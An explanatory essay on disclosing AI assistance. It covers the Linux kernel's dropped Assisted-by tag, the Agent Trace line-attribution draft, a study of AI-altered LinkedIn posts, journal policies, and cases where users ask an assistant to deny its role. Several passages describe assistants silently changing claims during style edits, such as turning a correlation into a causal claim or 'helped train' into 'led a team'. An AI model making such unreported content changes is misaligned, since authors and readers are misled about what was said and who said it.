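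Some developers suggested adding a few words about what the AI did. In a reply to Corbet, Konstantin Ryabitsev said he had taught his AI agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. In a message that Brauner (2026) answered, a developer proposed notes such as "translate commit message" and, less seriously, "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own.

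The tag also relied on contributors to disclose their AI use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended it in a July message because he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI work, but contributors who expect tougher review have a reason to leave the tag off. Someone replied in the same debate that contributors who hide AI use also risk losing maintainers' trust, though that risk only deters people who think they might be caught. According to Corbet, at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches before accepting them.

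By October the tag was on about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a forthcoming version of Linux, though developers believed AI use was far more common. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors didn't know about the rule, that others ignored it, and that Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers had decided to drop it. The documentation no longer includes it.

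The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* is more demanding. It asks contributors which tools they used, what they asked the tools to do, and which portions of the contribution the tools affected. It exempts spelling and grammar fixes but covers a file that an assistant generated and a person then "cleaned up by hand".

Where contributors disclose AI use affects who can use the information. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that developers wanted the disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and saw no need to keep it in the permanent changelog. A reviewer would see it there, but a programmer tracing a fault five years later might have to search old emails. US copyright still protects the parts that people wrote, but those parts could be harder to identify without a record of which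 parts AI wrote. The post goes too far in arguing that, without such a record, nobody could enforce the kernel's licence in the United States.

### What survives when a person rewrites the lines

Line-by-line records avoid relying on a contributor's memory. Git AI, for example, has coding agents report which lines they wrote and stores this in Git's notes, rather than trying to detect AI code afterwards. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, defines a common format for such records. Each record lists a file, a range of lines, and a contributor type, which can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". It can also link to the conversation that produced the code.

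In the draft's example, a model wrote lines 42 to 67 of a file. To learn who wrote line 50, a programmer uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit, and looks for a range that includes the line.

If a person later rewrites four of those 26 lines, blame leads to the person's commit for those four and to the AI's for the other 22. If the person instead changes the indentation of the whole passage, an ordinary blame search attributes all 26 lines to them, though they wrote none of the logic. The old record still exists, but the search no longer leads to it. The new commit could have its own record with the type "mixed", but only if the person's tools create one. "Mixed" also covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that AI edited, so it doesn't show who supplied the substance.

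The draft lets tools store a hash of each range, so that they can recognise code after somebody moves it. This works only for code that nobody has changed. The draft also leaves open how to handle a rebase, an operation that replaces old commits with new ones and can leave a record pointing to a commit that is no longer in use. (Its sample records need correcting too. They give the version as "0.1.0", which the draft's own rules for that field don't allow.)

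Git blame therefore attributes each line to the last person or tool that changed it, whereas the kernel's guidelines are concerned with where the material came from. The guidelines are closer to what a reviewer needs, because if a model chose an unsafe way to check passwords, the weakness can remain even after a person has retyped every line.

### Restyled posts and posts with new content

Readers of ordinary prose have no commit history to check, and they can't easily make up for a missing disclosure by reading closely. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, a study dated 5 November. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, rework each of six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 using four prompts. Three prompts asked for a change of style: to refine the post, to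 refine it for LinkedIn, or to do so without making it sound like AI. The fourth asked the model to refine the post for LinkedIn and add one new idea.

This produced 48 altered posts. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, all without labels, and rated each post's trustworthiness and transparency on five-point scales. They then judged whether a person had written each post without AI.

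The altered posts scored 0.016 points higher than the originals for trustworthiness (95% interval −0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 higher for transparency (−0.113 to 0.139). Both intervals include zero and rule out a large average effect in this sample.

Participants were right about the posts' origin in 49.1% of 856 judgements and wrong in 37.7%, and answered "don't know" in the rest. They showed some ability to tell the posts apart, although the researchers describe the overall result as near chance. When participants gave a definite answer, they attributed 25% of the original posts to AI (48 of 192) and 50% of the altered posts (276 of 551), taking the other half of the altered posts for purely human work. Asking a model not to sound like AI didn't help disguise its work. Participants identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of the posts from the plain "refine" prompt.

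The prompt that added an idea matters most for disclosure. Its posts scored 0.233 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.242 higher for transparency than those from the plain prompt. One of the transparency questions asked whether it was clear what the information was based on, and here some of the information was based on nothing the author had supplied. (Compared with the human originals, the prompt's advantage was not statistically reliable across both models.)

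Joos and colleagues place the restyling prompts and the added-idea prompt at different stages of AI involvement, and argue that prompts that add content deserve separate treatment. That distinction is sensible, but a response to a restyling prompt can still change the content. The researchers used embeddings and measures such as vocabulary to check that the altered posts stayed similar overall to the originals. A post could pass those checks even if the assistant had changed "some" to "many", so an author who asked only for a new style still needs to know whether the assistant changed the claims.

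### Is the assistant a spelling checker or a ghostwriter?

People who see no duty to disclose often compare an assistant to a spelling checker, which nobody credits, or to a ghostwriter. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's words deceives hardly anyone, because audiences know that ministers have speechwriters and still hold ministers responsible for what they say. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made a similar argument about code in October. According to Linuxiac, he rejected rules against particular tools and sarcastically suggested that developers should also give up compilers, the programs that translate their code for the machine. He cares about whether developers understand what they submit.

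The opposing argument is that readers treat a text as evidence about its writer. They may infer how much effort the writer made, what the writer knows, or whether the writer means it. For example, Todasco and Cesare's readers thought a story had taken far longer to write if it had a human's name on it. Using a spelling checker barely affects such judgements, but using a ghostwriter does, and not disclosing it is harmless only where the audience expects a ghostwriter.

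The LinkedIn result doesn't settle this dispute, because people can fail to notice a substitution and still object when they learn of it. Joos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label attributed their profiles to an AI writing assistant, though people had written every profile. They also cite a larger, more recent experiment in which an AI label had no significant effect on credibility.

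A condolence letter is the hardest case for the ghostwriter comparison, because the bereaved person wants to know that somebody thought about them, and few people expect a private letter to have a ghostwriter. If the sender wrote down their memories in a second language and an assistant corrected the grammar, the thought is still the sender's and there is nothing to disclose. If the assistant wrote the whole letter from "my colleague's father died", the letter implies an effort that the sender didn't make. A signed card with a printed verse doesn't give that impression, because everyone can see that the verse is printed. The sender would do better to write two plain sentences of their own than to add a footnote about AI, which would be odd in a condolence letter. If the assistant has added "I will always remember his laugh" and the sender never met the father, the sender has to remove that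 sentence even if the letter discloses the assistant's help.

Whether a job applicant should disclose AI help with a cover letter depends on the job. An employer hiring a warehouse worker reads the letter for facts about experience, and applicants have long had friends or paid advisers improve their wording. An employer hiring a press officer may also read it as a writing sample, and then an undisclosed AI draft would mislead the employer about the main skill the job requires. Employers can prevent most of the confusion by stating in the advertisement what help they allow. For both jobs, an edit the assistant doesn't tell the applicant about can be worse than undisclosed help. If the assistant has changed "helped to train two colleagues" to "led a team", the applicant will be making a false claim, perhaps without noticing.

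A scientific paper is different again, because most readers care about the evidence, not how long the prose took to write, and that favours the spelling checker comparison. The ghostwriter comparison works badly, since medical journals have long objected to unacknowledged human ghostwriters, who can hide a drug company's influence on a paper.

Journals mostly try to separate help with language from help with substance, but they draw the line in different places. Under policies in force in 2025, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asked authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and didn't allow them to list a chatbot as an author. Elsevier required a declaration but exempted basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. Springer Nature exempted more, including AI copy-editing that improved the style and readability of text the authors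 had written. An author who used a model to make a discussion section more readable would have had to declare it to Elsevier but not to Springer Nature.

All these rules assume that authors know what kind of help they received. Suppose an author asks an assistant to improve the style of a paper, and it changes "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" to "coffee prevents strokes". This edit turns a correlation into a causal claim. If the author doesn't notice, they will sincerely but wrongly declare that the assistant helped only with language, and readers may act on a conclusion that the study didn't support.

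### When a user asks the assistant to deny its part

An assistant doesn't need to insist on disclosure every time it edits something. Leaving out a notice that nobody requires or expects is different from making a false statement, and adding "Edited with AI" to a condolence letter without asking would itself be an unrequested change. The assistant can tell the user what it changed, mention a journal's or employer's disclosure rule if it knows of one, and let the user decide whether to disclose.

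Suppose an author had the assistant write a paper's discussion section and now asks it to answer a journal's question about AI use with "No AI tools were used". The assistant should decline, because the journal will rely on the answer, and offer a true statement instead: "An AI assistant drafted the discussion section, and the authors checked and revised it." It should keep the second clause only if the authors did check and revise the section. Similarly, if the assistant handles someone's email and a recipient sincerely asks whether AI wrote the last message, it can decline to discuss the user's affairs, but it shouldn't say that a person wrote it.

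A request to make text "sound less like AI" is harder to judge. Many people dislike the style, and an assistant can help them change it. But if the user says they want to get a generated essay past a teacher who forbids AI, the rewriting serves the same purpose as the false answer on the journal's form, and the assistant should refuse it too.

An assistant should also be careful with honest declarations, because it usually knows only about its own part. It can confirm that it corrected the grammar in this conversation, but not that the user wrote the original without another model's help. In a similar situation, the kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to review the code, add the line and take responsibility for it.
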